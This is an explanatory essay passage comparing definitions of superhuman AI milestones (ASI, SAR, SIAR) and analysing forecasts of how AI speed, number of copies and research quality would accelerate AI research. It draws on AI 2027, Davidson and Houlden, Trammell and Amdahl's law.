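Google DeepMind's definition of ASI compares AI with organisations. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AGI" for a system at about the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" for one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As an illustration, an ASI should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. It should also finish in a tenth of the time or less.

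They set the standard this high partly to avoid having to say where an individual AI ends and a group begins. One ASI might consist of millions of instances that interact with the world in parallel. If the standard were the best individual human, someone would have to decide whether a million cooperating instances count as one individual or a million. Comparing the ASI with the best that any human group could do makes that decision unnecessary. Like the score devised by Legg and Hutter, who are both among the paper's authors, this standard is based only on results.

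The definition limits the experts to 2010 technology because humans become more capable as their tools improve. In the extreme case, they could match an ASI on any task by building an ASI and asking it for the answer. Bostrom calls this kind of capability indirect reach, and the definition has to exclude it. Genewein and colleagues think that ten years and 2010 technology would not be enough for the experts to build an ASI.

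They also consider defining ASI as a system that performs about as well alone as it does with help from a large group of humans, which is close to Cotra's test with no loss permitted. They reject this definition partly because it could be a much higher standard, since humans might still contribute something when the AI they work with is far into the range of superintelligence.

Speed and numbers alone might meet much of the standard they chose. A group of 20,000 experts does 200,000 years of work in a decade. Doing that much in one year would take 200,000 copies of an AI of merely expert ability running at human speed, or about 6,700 copies at 30 times human speed. A workforce as large and fast as ASARA's, with expertise in the right field, would do 900,000 years of work in a year. The AI workers might also cooperate better than people do, because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, AI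 systems can copy their memories as well as their programs and share what they learn directly with one another.

More hours of work don't always produce better results, though. Some tasks need a single unexpected idea, and a group may do no better on those than its best member. The definition covers such tasks because it lets the human side use either its best individual or a group of the ideal size. Speed might help an ordinary AI here, but extra copies might not. An AI also can't easily meet the time limit by thinking faster if the task needs slow experiments. For example, if it has to follow patients for five years, it can't finish in one year unless it is clever enough to find another way to answer the question. The definition therefore requires some quality by including "virtually all tasks", but it doesn't specify how much.

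By this standard a SAR isn't an ASI, because its abilities need not extend beyond AI research. A TED-AI would probably fall between the two levels. Genewein and colleagues grant that a system that only matched experts across a broad range of tasks would arguably also be a form of superintelligence.

### The definitions side by side

In the table, "any" means that the definition sets no separate requirement, so the AI may make up for a weakness in one column with strength in another.

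| Milestone | Speed | Numbers | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC, AI 2027 | 30 times the best coder's task speed | 30 per human researcher, on 5% of company compute | Best human coders |
| SAR, AI 2027 | 30 times the best researcher's task speed | As for SC | Best human AI researchers |
| SIAR, AI 2027 | As for SAR | As for SC | Above the best by twice the best-to-median gap, in labour value |
| ASI, AI 2027 | As for SAR, by implication | As for SC, by implication | A similar gap at every cognitive task |
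| ASARA, Davidson and Houlden | 30 times human thinking speed | 30 per human researcher | The company's average researcher |
| AC, AI Futures Project | Any | Any that fit in 5% of project compute | Any, if total output matches the human coding staff |
| SAR, AI Futures Project | Enough to replace the research staff | Enough to replace the research staff, on 1% of compute for taste and 5% for coding | Taste of the project's best researcher |
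| SIAR, AI Futures Project | As for the December SAR | As for the December SAR | Above the best by twice the best-to-median gap, in standard deviations |
| TED-AI, AI Futures Project | Enough to do the jobs | Enough to fill any tenth of US remote jobs on half of US AI compute | Top experts in the summary, but the test is replacing workers |
| ASI, AI Futures Project | Enough to do the jobs | Enough to automate the jobs; no separate figure | Above the best by twice the best-to-median gap, in 95% of remote jobs |
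| Full automation of AI research, Cotra | Any | Any | Any, if progress falls by less than 25% without technical staff |
| ASI, Genewein and colleagues | About 10 times as fast as the human group | Any | Any, if results beat tens of thousands of experts |

### A crowd and a genius

Two imaginary systems show how much the choice of definition can matter. The *crowd* consists of 30,000 copies of one AI, which together use 5% of the computing power of a company with 1,000 researchers. Each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a human and is about as good as an average professional in every field, including AI research. The *genius* is a single AI that its makers can't copy. It works at human speed, and at every cognitive task it exceeds the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median.

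The crowd is what Davidson and Houlden mean by ASARA, and it should easily qualify as an Automated Coder. The genius is neither, because one worker at human speed can't write all the code for a company of 1,000 researchers, however good its programs are.

Above the AC, the AI Futures Project's December ladder measures research taste, and by that measure the order reverses. The genius has the judgment of a SIAR, while the crowd has that of an average researcher, unless its numbers and speed produce better choices. The genius is still not a SAR, because a SAR must also be able to replace the coders. But a company that kept its human coders and let the genius choose a few crucial experiments would get the kind of judgment that separates a SAR from an AC.

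The summary and the job test in the definition of TED-AI measure different kinds of superintelligence. Only the genius meets the summary's requirement of being better than top experts at everything. In the job test, the crowd could probably fill a tenth of the country's remote jobs if it had half of the country's AI computing power to run extra copies, while the genius could fill one job at a time.

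The crowd probably does best by Genewein and colleagues' standard, if its average professionals count as experts. It can put 900,000 years of work into a problem in one year, while 20,000 humans supply 200,000 in ten. The genius can put in only one year of work in the same year, which might be enough for a problem that depends on one deep idea, but not for designing every part of an airliner.

Neither system reaches even the lowest milestone of AI 2027. The crowd has enough copies and they run fast enough, but they are average coders, so they don't finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best coder. The genius has no copies. However, it does meet the one-line summary of the highest milestone, which requires only that an AI be much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

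## How much does each of the three speed up AI research in forecasts?

Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast for AI 2027, published in April 2025, gives separate estimates of how much speed, numbers and quality would accelerate AI research. They acknowledge that much of it is guesswork, and AI Futures Project replaced it with a new model that December.

Forecasters still compare actual progress with the AI 2027 scenario. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues reported an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. But a doubling is too small to test most of the scenario's progress multipliers, which are 5 for a superhuman coder (SC), 25 for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR),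 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and 2,000 for artificial superintelligence (ASI). All four apply when a company's computing power stays about the same.

### Coding 100 times faster

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a superhuman coder (SC) to make the coding part of research about 100 times faster, because its agents are fast, numerous and as good as the best human coder. They expect research as a whole to speed up far less, since people still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Most of the benefit comes from using abundant coding labour to get more out of the same chips.

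The largest gain on Kokotajlo and Lifland's list, a factor of 1.5 to 3, comes from concentrating computing power on the most valuable project. Suppose a team has a fifth of the company's computing power. If the team got all of it today, it might go only 1.5 times as fast, because many of the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the team could go about five times as fast. Smaller experiments contribute a factor of 1.2 to 2, avoiding wasted runs another 1.2 to 2, and more informative experiments 1.1 to 1.5. The last factor, 0.8 to 1, may lower the total because the agents are copies with the same blind spots. Together these factors give 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lower to 5.

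### Thirty times the speed

The SAR estimate starts from a scenario in which a digital copy replaces each human researcher and finishes tasks 30 times as fast. As in the fast laboratory described earlier, each copy has a thirtieth as much experiment compute per hour of its own time as the human had. The benefit of speed therefore depends on how well researchers can work with less compute.

The evidence on this is thin. Six AI safety researchers answered an informal poll on Slack, and their median guess was that they would work 60% as fast with a tenth of the compute. One guessed 20%, and another expected no slowdown in theoretical work. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought research at the leading companies needs more compute than the respondents' work does, so they lowered the figure to 40%. They extrapolated from this to a thirtieth of the compute and got 22%, which gives a speed factor of 30 ×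 0.22, or about 7.

The last step contains a small arithmetical error. Their formula is a power law, in which every tenfold cut in compute slows research by the same proportion:

0.4^(log 30 / log 10) = 0.4^1.477 ≈ 0.26.

The speed factor should therefore be nearly 8, which would raise the final SAR estimate from 26 to about 29. The adjustment from 60% to 40% matters much more. The same formula would give a speed factor of 14 with the poll's median of 60%, and less than 3 with the lowest answer of 20%.

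A power law may also be the wrong curve. The Slack group's median guess was that ten times *more* compute would make them 1.18 times as fast, but a power law that fits their 60% answer predicts 1.67 times. A Twitter poll with 185 responses put the gain from the same increase between 1.2 and 2 times, while the 40% figure implies 2.5. If these guesses are roughly right, each further cut in compute slows research more than the one before. Research with a thirtieth of the compute would then be slower than the formula predicts, and the mistaken 22% could be closer to the true speed than the correctly calculated 26%.

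Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagreed about how much it matters that an AI doesn't need to sleep. An AI that works around the clock is arguably 60 or 100 times as fast as a person, so Lifland would have raised the speed factor to about 10. Kokotajlo kept it at 7 because extra working hours are less valuable than faster thinking and the polls had asked only about a tenfold cut in compute.

### More copies, better researchers and lost diversity

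Having 30 times as many researchers adds only a factor of 3, because the work is hard to divide and the number of experiments is limited. Kokotajlo and Lifland got this figure by brainstorming what the extra researchers could do. They could watch experiments and stop them at the right moment, put 30 times as much thought into designing each one, and analyse the results more carefully. They could also pursue work that needs few experiments, such as theory.

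Most of these activities serve the same purpose as better research taste. The factor of 3 is therefore already based on the assumption that a company can get better judgment by running more copies, and no data support the assumed size of that improvement.

The next step raises every researcher to the level of the best. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher than if everyone were as good as the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times faster. Before seeing the answers, Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 times faster.

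A real company already has its best researchers, so it wouldn't gain the full factor of 6.25. The forecast assumes it would gain half as many doublings, which means taking the square root of 6.25 to get a factor of 2.5.

The final adjustment is for diversity. SARs are mostly copies of one system, so they are likely to share weaknesses, whereas human colleagues can often cover for one another. Kokotajlo and Lifland "wildly guess" that this multiplies progress by between 0.28 and 0.95, though their table has 0.25 as the lower end. The geometric mean of either range is about one half.

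| Change | Factor (90% range where given) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 30 times the speed | 7 | Compute polls, adjusted by judgment |
| 30 times the numbers | 3 (1.5 to 6) | Brainstorming |
| Everyone as good as the best | 2.5 (1.25 to 5) | Survey of eight researchers |
| Less diversity | 0.25 to 0.95 | Guess |
| All together | 26 (8 to 139) | Product of the above |

The diversity penalty roughly halves the total, so it cancels most of the gain from either numbers or quality. The penalty results from how a company would build its workforce, so a company that trained several different AI researchers might avoid part of the loss, although it would have to pay for the extra training.

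### Five interviews about 900 times the labour

A second estimate for the SAR is 24. It relies on interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, conducted in March 2024 for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). The researchers imagined that their company had 30 copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have additional compute to run the copies. The copies would be as able as the employees they replaced, so the scenario increased speed and numbers but not quality.

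The five researchers' answers varied widely. One thought that three years of ordinary progress would take two years, a speedup of 1.5, while another thought that 60 years of progress would take three, a speedup of 20. A third expected three years of progress in about four months but ten years of progress in three or four years, perhaps because the easy gains would soon run out. Most said the main obstacle was the time experiments take to run, and one said that experiments already had to wait for compute.

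Kokotajlo and Lifland summarised the answers with a geometric mean of about 5, which would be about 3.5 without the researcher who said 20. They doubled this because the interviews covered all AI progress, and roughly half of that comes from larger training runs, which the copies wouldn't speed up. Then they multiplied by 2.5 for quality.

The close match between 24 and 26, which surprised them, is weaker evidence than it looks because both estimates use the same factor of 2.5 from the same eight friends. More importantly, the interview estimate has no diversity penalty. It should have one, because a workforce of SARs is less varied than the original staff or a set of copies of every employee. With the penalty, the interview estimate falls from 24 to about 12. The two methods also disagree before any adjustment for quality or diversity. For copies of the existing staff, the step-by-step method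 gives 7 × 3 = 21, while the interviews give about 10.

The samples are also small and probably biased. Forethought found its five interviewees through professional contacts and thought they best represented researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The eight people in the other survey were friends of the forecasters.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland ask how much more slowly an AI company would progress if it had a fiftieth of the working time, a fifth of the staff, nobody better than today's median researcher, and the same total compute. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher and the main author, guesses that an ordinary company would make the same progress in at most a tenth of the time. If so, he argues, making researchers much faster, more numerous and better than they are today should speed up progress by a similar factor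 or more.

His best guess is that AI research would go about 20 times faster at a company with 50 times the speed, 50 times the staff and only world-class researchers. He assumes that lack of diversity is no longer a serious problem. AI 2027's factors give a speedup of about 52 times before the diversity penalty, with smaller increases in speed and staff, so his estimate is much more cautious.

The argument from slow companies has gaps, several of which Greenblatt discusses. One concerns quality. A few excellent researchers may be crucial, so losing them could hurt a company more than replacing everyone else with equally excellent people would help it.

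### A list that multiplies to 417

Kokotajlo and Lifland also tried extending the method they had used for the SC. They started from the SC's multiplier of 5 and listed the further gains from a SAR. More flexible priorities, better debugging and early stopping, and more use of small experiments each multiply it by 1.5 to 3. More informative experiments multiply it by 1.1 to 1.5, and shared blind spots by 0.3 to 1. Research taste has two entries, 2 to 8 for taste gained through the quantity of researchers and 1.5 to 5 for taste gained through their quality. The product is 417, with a 90% range of 130 to 1,900.

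Running a large number of copies improves taste by a factor of about 4, compared with about 2.7 for higher ability, taking the middle of each range. Both figures are guesses. If the first is even roughly right, a company could get much of the benefit of better judgment by running more copies.

They set the result aside because it felt too high and they trusted the other two methods more. A list like this probably overshoots because its entries overlap. A researcher with better taste will choose smaller experiments when they are good enough and abandon failing ones early, but the list counts those gains under taste and again under their own headings. Flexible priorities are already part of the SC's 5. Each improvement also leaves less for the next one to fix. For example, if bugs ruin half of all runs, fixing them doubles the number of useful runs but leaves fewer bad runs to stop early.

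The interviews have the same problem. Forethought asked separately about the gains from bug-free experiments, better design, smaller experiments and better use of resources. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that these answers multiply to about 14 on average, nearly three times the direct estimates of the overall speedup. For the researcher who expected an overall speedup of 20, even the lowest separate answers multiply to 400. Another researcher's answers multiply to only about 1.5, less than the threefold speedup that person expected for the first three years' worth of progress. Some answers covered only the experimental part of a project, so their product need not match the overall estimate.

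This also casts doubt on the SC's multiplier, because it comes from the same kind of list. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite the implausible SAR result as a reason to choose a number lower than 5.8, but they reduce it only to 5. If their list overshoots as much as the interviewees' answers did on average, the SC's multiplier should be about 2.

### From 25 to 250 through better taste

A SIAR has the same speed and numbers as a SAR, so the tenfold rise from 25 to 250 comes entirely from quality. Kokotajlo and Lifland take it from their survey of eight, which also asked about research taste separately from engineering. The median answer was that a company whose staff all had the best researcher's taste would progress 3.25 times as fast as one whose staff all had the median researcher's taste. A SIAR is two such gaps above the best human, which gives two more factors of 3.25:

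3.25 × 3.25 ≈ 10.6, rounded to 10.

They use the figure for taste instead of the overall 6.25 because engineering should no longer hold back a company that has SARs.

Squaring the gap also magnifies any mistake in it. A SIAR's multiplier would be nearly 1,000 with a gap of 6.25, but only 100 if the true gap were 2. In the comments on the LessWrong post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Greenblatt guesses that the median employee is 10 times worse at using compute than the best one, though nobody in this exchange had measured the gap. A gap of 10 would make a SIAR 100 times better than the best employee and raise the multiplier to 2,500.

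The calculation also assumes that better taste keeps speeding up research far above the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland see no sign of the gains levelling off among the best humans, and they think the most intelligent possible AIs could be at least 1,000 times better than top humans at selecting experiments. They also speculate that if there were a thousand or a million Earths, somebody on one of them would have taste about 10 times better than that of anyone alive today. One of Forethought's interviewees disagreed, saying that many people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another thought that a few experiments might provide most of the value, in which case choosing better could help a great deal.

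The post's main objection is based on Amdahl's law, which holds that the parts of a process that can't be sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI gave no help with tasks that make up 1% of the work, research could go at most 100 times faster. This is a strong objection to forecasts that depend on doing the same work faster, but a weaker one to forecasts that depend on better research taste, because better taste reduces the amount of slow work.

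A follow-up post, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, mostly withdraws the objection, because a SAR by definition outperforms people at every activity the research involves. But it still calls the largest multipliers hard to believe. At 2,000 times the normal pace, even a minor shortage of real-world data could stall the research unless the AI found a way around it.

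The final rise, from 250 to 2,000, also comes from quality. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that an ASI is about 1.25 SAR-to-SIAR jumps above a SIAR, which would multiply the speedup by about 18. They lowered this factor to 8 because they expected diminishing returns.

### Dividing up the forecast

The factors multiply, so counting doublings makes them easier to compare. A speed factor of 7, for example, is 2.8 doublings. The table below uses the step-by-step estimate for the SAR. It subtracts the diversity penalty from the gain in numbers because the penalty comes from using copies.

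| Milestone | Speed | Numbers, after lost diversity | Quality | Total doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAR (about 25) | 2.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| SIAR (about 250) | 2.8 | 0.6 | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| ASI (about 2,000) | 2.8 | 0.6 | 7.6 | 11.0 |

Speed provides about 60% of the doublings at SAR but only a quarter at ASI, while quality's share rises from 28% to 69%. The number of AIs never provides more than about an eighth. If the diversity penalty counts against quality instead, the number of AIs provides a third at SAR and 14% at ASI, where quality still provides 60%.

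Quality has an even larger effect on the dates. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate is that human researchers alone would take 19 years to get from SAR to SIAR, in addition to the 95 years from SIAR to ASI mentioned earlier. With the multiplier rising from 25 to 2,000 over the two steps, they take a little under half a year in total. If taste above the best human's brought no further speedup, the multiplier would stay at 25 and the two steps would take about four and a half years.

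## Is a faster researcher worth more than many copies?

In the takeoff forecast for AI 2027, running an AI 30 times as fast makes AI research 7 times as fast, while running 30 times as many copies adds only a factor of 3. Either change adds the same number of hours of thought. The difference matters because a company with a fixed stock of chips can choose between running many slow copies of an AI and fewer fast ones.

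### Where the extra hours go

A team can't always match a fast researcher, because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones. If a second bug becomes visible only after somebody fixes the first, thirty programmers will find it no sooner than one. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that many problems in reasoning, decision making and the modelling of changing systems require more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation. Some of the support comes from complexity theory, which distinguishes problems that many processors can share efficiently from problems that, as far as anyone knows, they can't. Further support comes from language models, which do better when they write out intermediate steps and build each one on the last.

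People who work at the same time also duplicate each other's work. Two of them may test the same idea, or one may spend a month on an approach that a colleague's result would have ruled out in a week. A fast researcher testing the same ideas one at a time would know each result before starting on the next idea. Copies of one model probably duplicate more work than people do, because they tend to have the same hunches.

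Using many copies also means that somebody has to divide the work and combine the results. *Your Architecture Is the Bottleneck, Not the Model*, a programmer's blog post about teams of coding agents, gives the example of a job in which 80% of the changes depend on earlier ones. Six agents could finish it at most 1.2 times as fast as one, and planning the split and merging the changes can easily use up that gain.

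A faster researcher is worth more than many copies because some research steps must be done in order, and because copies duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. Waiting for experiments doesn't explain the difference, since it reduces the value of both speed and numbers.

### The exponent lambda

Economists usually combine these losses into one number, written λ (lambda):

useful labour = (total labour)^λ.

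If λ is 1, doubling the number of workers doubles the useful work, and if λ is 0, extra workers add nothing. At λ = 0.5, having 30 times as many copies is equivalent to making the original copies about 5.5 times faster (30^0.5). The exponent doesn't apply to speed, because a faster worker takes the same steps in the same order.

Small changes in λ make an enormous difference to how many copies it takes to match one fast worker:

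| λ | Speedup that 30 times the copies are worth | Increase in copies needed to match 30 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 7.7 | 290 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 900 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 24 million |

Davidson and Houlden use 0.6 for λ. They add a second exponent of 0.5 because research needs experiment compute as well as labour. In their model, 30 times the speed therefore makes progress 30^0.5, or 5.5, times as fast, while 30 times the copies makes it 30^(0.6 × 0.5), or 2.8, times as fast. (This 5.5 is unrelated to the one in the table, because it comes from the shortage of compute rather than the difficulty of working in parallel.) The results are close to AI 2027's 7 and 3, but both sets of numbers are guesses. Davidson and Houlden say in a footnote that they know of no good evidence about the value of λ.

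Their uncertainty range is also odd. They let the product of the two exponents vary from 0.15 to 0.6. If the exponent for labour stays at 0.5, λ runs from 0.3 to 1.2, and any value above 1 means that extra workers make the existing ones more productive. That can happen in a team of specialists, but λ is meant to capture diminishing returns.

The nearest thing to data on this loss comes from growth economists, who call it "stepping on toes". *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled published estimates of how the output of new knowledge responds to research resources. The average was around 0.2, much lower than the forecasters' figure. At that value, thirty times as many researchers do only about twice as much useful work.

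There are good reasons not to simply use 0.2 in a forecast. Sequeira and Neves found some evidence of publication bias, and the estimates depend on method. For instance, they are higher when a study measures research effort by labour and lower when it covers only rich countries. The studies also concern human researchers. A country that trains ten times as many scientists may have to accept weaker ones, whereas every copy of an AI is equally capable. But human scientists differ from one another in ways that copies don't, and nobody has shown whether λ is higher or lower for AI systems than for people.

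### Trammell's ceiling on parallel work

A power law also has no upper limit. At λ = 0.5, a million times as many researchers always do a thousand times as much useful work, even if they have only ten minutes. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible. He proposes a ceiling instead in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026).

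A manufacturer that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods by repeating what it already does. Doubling the researchers in a laboratory doesn't guarantee twice the progress, because people can reuse an idea without limit, so a second copy of the same blueprint is worth almost nothing. More researchers speed up progress only if the laboratory can divide the work into different useful tasks, carry them out simultaneously and combine the results.

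Trammell calls the means of doing this *parallelization technology*. His example is a factory where robots make robots. No number of present-day engineers with present-day tools could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run tests side by side, so the factory could make use of more engineers at once. In AI, he cites Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. Effective research is then the smaller of two quantities:

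effective research = min(research inputs, parallelization technology).

Better tools can raise the ceiling, but at any given moment it is finite. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past, which would explain why standard growth models leave the ceiling out. Automated research could reverse this by increasing the number of researchers extremely quickly. He distinguishes three cases:

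- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the ceiling makes no difference and the explosion goes ahead as in the standard models.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technological frontier as a whole, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

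This weakens the usual argument from historical data. In the standard model, full automation leads to an explosion if the quality of AI algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs that produced it. In Trammell's model, the same history is compatible with all three cases. The data still have some value, because neither model produces an explosion on a fixed supply of inputs if quality has grown more slowly than inputs.

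Trammell argues that a company could not get enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Even a 10-trillion-parameter model in which each parameter is a single bit has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and light would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that stored them all. More realistic research still has two bottlenecks. Training runs consist partly of computations that must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs but don't shorten each run. Researchers also need to avoid overlapping plans and learn from one another's results.

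Copies may be much easier to coordinate than people. They can start with identical memories of a project, without years of education, and share code and experiment logs. Davidson and Houlden guess that if AIs could exchange internal signals instead of words, large teams might become 3 to 10 times as capable. Trammell allows that easier coordination could bring a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. But a population that keeps growing will eventually reach the new limit too. Copies of today's AIs also have strongly correlated biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

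He doesn't estimate how fast parallelization technology improves, so we can't tell from his argument which case applies. He proposes an experiment that could help. Researchers would give larger and larger populations of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT train more efficiently, and measure how much progress each population makes in a fixed time. They could then see when additional agents mostly duplicate work, and how much that point shifts with better coordination tools. The time limit is meant to separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the ordinary tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

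In the accompanying paper, Trammell also suggests studying the past improvements to NanoGPT. If each one helps regardless of the others, people could have found them all at the same time. If they help mainly in combination, people probably had to find them in order. Studying them would take fewer resources than the experiment but would reveal little about duplication or coordination.

The ceiling limits only the number of researchers, not their speed or quality. Trammell himself lists better research taste as a separate way for automation to speed up research. A company with more copies than it can coordinate could also run fewer of them at a higher speed.

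### Trading copies for speed on the same chips

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and tokens per second roughly measures how fast they work. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. One reading can serve many copies at once, but the chip must also read each copy's own record of its task so far, so every copy slows down as more of them share the chip. An operator who wants speed puts fewer copies on each chip and spreads the model over several chips, which read different parts of it at the same time.

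AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* estimates the extremes of the trade-off between speed and number of copies for a 10-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 specialised chips of a kind that might exist in 2027. At one extreme, the chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, and they don't have enough memory to run more. At the other, they run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second, and communication between chips limits any further increase in speed. Moving from the first to the second makes each copy 30 times as fast but cuts the number of copies by a factor of 440, so total thinking falls by a factor of about 15.

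Whether the fast extreme is still better depends on λ. The two break even when 440^λ = 30, or λ ≈ 0.56, so the ordinary guesses of 0.5 and 0.6 lead to opposite choices.

An operator can also choose a speed between the two extremes. In the same forecast, a company in early 2027 runs 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second on 4,000 of these chips. Compared with the slow extreme on the same hardware, each copy runs five times as fast, but total thinking falls by about an eighth. This compromise does more useful work than either extreme if λ is 0.5 or 0.6. If λ is 0.2, the company should choose the fast extreme, which would be about 2.5 times as productive as the compromise.

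The takeoff forecast gives similar figures for its superhuman AI researchers, with 200,000 copies running at about 400 tokens a second on 5% of the company's compute. The company might also run a few copies on special chips at up to about 2,000 tokens a second. The obvious use for these faster copies would be work that everyone else is waiting for.

Commercial services passed 400 tokens a second for strong models in 2026. Cerebras, which makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer, runs OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second. Cerebras (2026) describes it as the same model at the same numerical precision as the standard version, so the extra speed doesn't reduce quality. Only selected customers had access at first, according to Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026). The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens a second for Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter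 Chinese model, on Cerebras hardware. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that this was 6.7 times as fast as the best cloud provider using graphics processors (GPUs), the usual chips for AI.

GPUs can also run models fast. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra produces tokens up to eight times as fast in Ultrafast mode as in standard mode. But adding GPUs may not speed up a single answer. Cerebras explains that chips sharing a model have to synchronise after every layer, and past some point this takes more time than the extra hardware saves.

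The highest speeds belong to smaller models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* gives a speed of more than 1,000 tokens a second for a reduced version of a coding model. Willison (2026) describes a custom chip from the startup Taalas that runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, at 17,000 tokens a second. That is more than 20 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the Llama model is much less capable. The published speeds for all of these services leave out how many copies the hardware can run at once, which is needed to weigh speed against number of copies.

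### A million and a half years of work in one month

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used a month from the AI 2027 scenario to ask why superintelligence should take so much work to invent. In October 2027 of the scenario, a company has 330,000 superhuman AI researchers thinking at 57 times human speed. In that month they do

330,000 × 57 ÷ 12 ≈ 1.6 million person-years

of research. A team of 100 people would need nearly 16,000 years to put in as many hours. Byrnes himself thinks that current language models won't lead to superintelligence, but that once a new kind of AI begins to be useful, dozens or hundreds of person-years might be enough to finish the job.

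A member of the AI 2027 team replied that the total means little without a discount for parallel work. The 330,000 copies are 3,300 times as many as a team of 100. If having that many more researchers speeds up the work 50-fold instead of 3,300-fold, the month is equivalent to 50 × 57 ÷ 12, or about 240 years of work by the team of 100. The reply's 50-fold figure implies a λ of about 0.48. The month would be equivalent to about 610 years with Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6, and 24 years with the economists' average of 0.2.

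The estimates for the same month therefore range from 24 years to almost 16,000 years. They differ only in their assumptions about the copies, because the 57-fold speed turns a month into just under five years in every case.

Even the 240-year figure may mislead, because the company has only one month's worth of experiment compute, whereas a human team working for 240 years could run experiments the whole time.

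### Amdahl's law and the slow step

Amdahl's law, the objection to AI 2027 mentioned earlier, has an exact form. If a fraction f of any job becomes S times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S)

times as fast. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies this to science. Speeding up 40% of the work by a factor of 90 makes the whole only about 1.65 times as fast, and infinite speed would bring it just to 1.67. For extra copies, the stubborn part is work that has to happen in order. For faster thinking, it is mostly waiting for experiments.

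If the obstacle is tasks that AI can't yet do, the law is less strict than it looks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) proves a limit on research capacity that holds even with unlimited compute:

capacity ≤ L × (1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

Here L is human labour, a is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ, which is below 1, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0, there is no substitution and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, so automating 90% of tasks raises capacity at most tenfold. If σ is 0.5, the limit is a hundredfold. Both limits grow without bound as a approaches 1. This fits the conclusion in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough.

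However, an AI that does every researcher's job still has to wait for training runs, because they aren't human tasks it can take over. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept this, and expect hardware and delays to cause sharply diminishing returns unless AIs also get better at choosing experiments. They answer the objection from Amdahl's law by arguing that better choices remove some of the waiting.

Suppose a project needs ten week-long training runs in a row, with a week of thought after each, for a total of 20 weeks. Researchers who think 30 times as fast finish in a little over ten weeks, and no speedup in thinking could get them below ten. But researchers with good enough judgment to reach the same result in two runs finish in four weeks while thinking at an ordinary human pace. If they also think 30 times as fast, they finish in just over two weeks, almost ten times as fast as the original project.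 *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments, relies on the same mechanism.

The reply holds only to the extent that judgment can replace data. If the project needs ten runs because nobody could predict the results, even a researcher with excellent judgment can't finish it with two.

### Where extra speed stops helping

Extra speed saves little time once thinking takes up only a small part of the schedule. In the ten-run project, going from 30 to 300 times human speed saves about two days out of ten weeks.

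Cerebras's own measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol show a small version of the same effect. The fast version was 6.9 times as fast as the standard version on difficult exam questions, where almost all the time goes to the model's thinking, and 5.6 times as fast on professional tasks in law, finance and engineering. If the model's thinking sped up equally in both tests, Amdahl's formula implies that about 4% of the original time on the professional tasks went to something else, so even an infinitely fast model would finish them only about 25 times as fast. The calculation is rough, but the maximum speedup should be much lower for AI research that depends on week-long training runs.

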